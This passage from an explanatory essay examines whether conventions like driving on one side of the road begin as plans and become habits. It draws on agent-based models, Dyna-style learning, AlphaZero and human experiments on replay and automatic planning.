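| Random | 0 | Lasting blocks of left and right form, with small radii inside them and larger ones near the borders |
| Random | 0, except for ten cycles at 1 | New blocks replace the old ones, and agents inside them consult as few neighbours as before |
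| Random | 0.15 | Blocks form, and some appear and vanish, including one that lasts about 150 cycles |
| Random | 0.30 | The pattern is more elaborate, and blocks still come and go |
| Not stated | 1 | No norm forms, but the radii do not all grow large |

He used the same random seed throughout, so the runs illustrate the idea without showing how often each result would occur.

Agents therefore consult fewer neighbours where a norm has settled and keep consulting more where two norms meet. But an agent with a radius of 1 still looks at two neighbours every time the program picks it. If every other agent switched to the right overnight, it would switch too at its next turn, because it stores nothing from its years on the left. These agents compute less as a norm settles, but they remain sensitive to what others do, so they have no habits in the technical sense. Epstein wanted his drivers to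 "start worrying again" if the norm began to break down.

The majority rule could make the agents rigid in another way. If the left side of the road wore out and keeping left had only a fifth of the payoff of keeping right, the best reply would be to keep right once more than one neighbour in six did, but an agent following the majority would wait until more than half did. Epstein notes that following the majority is the same as choosing the best reply only when the payoffs are symmetric. This rigidity would not grow with practice, though, because an agent follows the same rule in every cycle.

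### How could a plan become a habit?

The consolidation account also needs a way for a plan to produce a habit. In the repetition model of Miller and colleagues, a planned action strengthens a habit as much as an unplanned one does. When a planned action turns out well, its cached value also rises, so a model-free learner could take over in much the same way.

In both cases, a person has to act before the habit can grow. Dyna, a design for learning programs that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, also learns from imagined actions. Gershman, Markman and Otto explain in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* that such a program always uses its cached values to choose actions. Between choices, it recalls a situation and an action, uses its model of the world to simulate what would follow, and updates the cached value as if the simulated outcome had really happened.

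Suppose the driver who values left at 0.875 and right at 0 hears one evening that the other driver will keep right from tomorrow. Her learning rate is 0.5. If she imagines keeping left and meeting him on the wrong side, the value of left falls to 0.44. If she then imagines keeping right, the value of right rises to 0.5. The next morning, she keeps right based on her cached values alone, although she has never earned a reward for doing so. With a learning rate of 0.1, she would have to imagine each side six times before she valued right above left.

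This complicates the test in which an experimenter tells one driver what the other will do. A driver who switches may have planned at the wheel or the night before. To distinguish these, the experimenter could vary whether she gets the message seconds or hours before she drives. If planning has to retrain her cached values first, she should keep left in the first case and switch in the second. With enough imagined practice, a driver who relies on retrained values becomes hard to tell apart from one who plans at the wheel. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* suggests that a stored model-free policy is the counterpart in decision-making of memory consolidation. In a simulation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, an agent that had found a new reward in a maze drew 10,000 samples from memory to update its stored predictions. It then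 behaved exactly like a full planner on that task.

Planning can also train a policy directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, has a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible move. A search then explores the moves several steps ahead, using the rules of the game as a perfect model, and visits the promising ones more often. Training shifts each move's probability towards its share of the visits. If the network gives two moves 50% each and the first gets 80 of the search's 100 visits, training moves the probabilities towards 80% and 20%. The network's next probabilities then reflect part of what the search found, even before a new search begins.

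AlphaZero still searches when it plays. If the search were switched off, the network would choose moves without looking ahead. If the rules then changed, it would keep suggesting moves that suited the old rules until it was retrained on new searches. Under the consolidation account, people's practised responses would similarly outlast the reasons for them.

The habit memory in Éltető and Dayan's block-building planner learned from all the planner's choices, whether or not the plans behind them were good. If people learn this way, a group could settle into a badly reasoned convention as easily as a good one.

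Faster decisions may also be less flexible. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual* describes a simulated brain in which one part proposes plans and another approves or rejects them. At first, the proposals are almost random, and the system needs many rounds to find one it accepts. With training, it needs fewer rounds, but it then does worse in situations that differ from its training.

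Habits can also come before plans. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, built an agent that learned habitual behaviour by trial and error and then used it to plan for new goals. Many people may learn conventions in this order. A child can keep to one side of the pavement for years before she can explain why. The consolidation account may therefore be a better description of people who establish a convention than of those who grow up with it.

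### Does time to think change later choices?

If people learn as Dyna does, a pause should change their choices even when they experience nothing new. Gershman and colleagues tested this on University of Texas students. The students first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. Choosing A paid 2 cents and choosing B paid 1 cent, so nearly everyone chose A. They then practised only on the coloured screens and found that green paid at most 2 cents while blue paid up to 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again without seeing the results.

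Only the payment for the picture itself counted in this last phase, so an exact planner would have stayed with A. A purely model-free learner would also have stayed with A, because it had never collected the blue screen's rewards after choosing B. A learner like Dyna would have shifted to B, because simulating what follows B raises B's cached value.

In the first experiment, the share of choices for B rose from 12% to 56%. Among students who had to count tones while practising on the coloured screens, it rose only from 11% to 41%. In another experiment, everyone counted tones. Students who then sat quietly for three minutes listening to piano music chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who went straight to the last phase.

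The students might instead have planned during the last phase, wrongly counting the later rewards. Gershman and colleagues had some students count tones while making the final choices, which should have disrupted this planning. The counting made no detectable difference, even after the researchers stated more clearly that later choices would not affect earnings. The data were four to five times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence that the change had already happened, though the researchers say that other versions of model-based or model-free learning could probably reproduce their results.

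In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for the process in brain scans. Their 24 volunteers played thieves who chose a route through a building and then a place to steal from. In some games, the researchers changed the rewards at the second step while the volunteers practised only that step. During three 30-second rests, when the starting point was no longer on the screen, the researchers measured how strongly brain activity resembled the response to the kind of picture that had marked it.

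When the new rewards called for a different route, volunteers with more of this activity changed their first choice more (rank correlation 0.54). When average rewards had not changed, the correlation was −0.13. The researchers note that they did not manipulate the activity, so they can't show that it caused the change.

Rest may also make people less flexible. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain's magnetic fields while 40 people learned to move between eight pictures worth different amounts. Some people adapted poorly when the researchers changed the rewards or the positions of the pictures. During rests, these people replayed their previously preferred routes more than other participants did. This fits the idea that the brain uses rest to store a fixed policy, as the consolidation account requires. The two findings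 are compatible if the brain can rehearse either a revised plan or an old one during rest.

But replay is hard to detect in people at rest. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, found none in people who had just learned a network of pictures. When they added artificial replay to recordings made before the learning, their method detected it only if there was more than one replayed sequence per second. The method would therefore miss replay at plausible rates, so their negative result is weak evidence that replay was absent. They also struggled to produce a strong correlation between replay and people's performance, even when they built one into the data. Eldar and colleagues' result came from a predecessor of this method, so it should be treated with caution.

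Experiments that alter replay give stronger evidence that it has an effect. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* cites studies in which people learned things paired with sounds or smells, and remembered them better if the same sounds or smells were presented while they slept. Disrupting replay harmed later memory for places. But these studies measured memory, not whether people kept making a choice after it stopped being a good one.

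### Can planning itself become automatic?

In a footnote, Köster and colleagues mention an objection to the consolidation account: well-practised behaviour that survives distraction looks like habit but can still be model-based. The evidence comes from *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), in which people trained on the two-step task for three days.

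On some trials, two digits of different physical sizes flashed above the pictures for the first choice. After the trial's result, the volunteers had to say which digit had been physically larger or which had the higher value, so they had to keep the digits in mind while they made their choices. One group of 22 did blocks of these trials every day. Another group of 23 practised without the digits for two days and first saw them on the third.

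On the first day, the digits made people plan less, lowering the planning weight $w$ by 0.12. The second group showed no detectable drop on the third day, although its members had done only 20 practice trials with the digits. In the first group, $w$ rose by 0.32 on trials with digits between the first day and the third, compared with 0.11 on ordinary trials.

These people had not become habitual, at least by this measure. With practice, they planned as much while distracted as when they were not, although the digits still slowed their learning and made their choices more random. The researchers excluded 16 of their 65 volunteers for getting too many of the digit questions wrong, so the results describe people who could do two things at once. They excluded four others for unusual choices.

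Economides and colleagues also considered two explanations in which people do not plan while choosing. People may have learned to do the calculation at the end of each trial and store the result as a cached value, as Dyna would. Or they may have found a rule of thumb that imitates planning, like the programs that Akam and colleagues simulated. Economides and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations from automatic planning with their data.

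The finding also may not extend to conventions. The rewards in the two-step task kept drifting, so no single action was worth making automatic, and practice could only make recalculating easier. A driver who keeps right gets the same good result for years, much like a rat that presses one lever for one food. Economides and colleagues suggest that this difference decides whether practice strengthens habits or planning. Yet researchers have mostly failed to make people's responses habitual through longer training, even when the action and its result stayed the same.

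The objection still matters for interpreting practised behaviour. A driver who keeps right while holding a conversation may be relying on habit or on well-practised planning. The same goes for the students who answered faster once both partners knew their shared ranking of colours.

### What should change with practice?

An experimenter could compare these accounts by teaching people a convention and testing them both early and late in practice. The experimenter could tell a person that her partner is about to switch, or distract her while she chooses.

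| How people follow the convention | Early in practice | After long practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning throughout | They find the convention by trial and error, and news about the partner makes no difference | News about the partner still makes no difference |
| Planning, then habit | They switch on hearing the news, but distraction disrupts their choices | They keep to the old side for a time after the news, especially if distracted or hurried |
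| Planning that becomes automatic | They switch on hearing the news, but distraction disrupts their choices | They switch on hearing the news, even when distracted |
| Planning that trains cached values during rest | They plan until their cached values are reliable | They keep to the old side if they must act at once, and switch if they have had time to think |
| Consulting fewer and fewer neighbours, as in Epstein's model | They look at many others before choosing | They look at very few others, but switch when those few do |

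The early tests distinguish model-free learning from the accounts that begin with planning. The existing evidence is mixed. Sweden's drivers behaved as planners would, but students in the colour game did no better when they knew they had to match their partner.

The late tests are harder to run because a laboratory convention may never get enough practice to become a habit, but experienced drivers already have that practice. Researchers could compare new and experienced drivers from a country that drives on the left when they first drive in one that drives on the right. Both groups know the rule and expect others to follow it. The experienced drivers should drift to the left more often than the new ones if practice turns the plan into a habit, particularly when they are talking or in a hurry, but no more often if practice only makes planning easier. Experienced drivers also handle a car better,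 so the researchers would have to count drifts to the wrong side separately from other mistakes.
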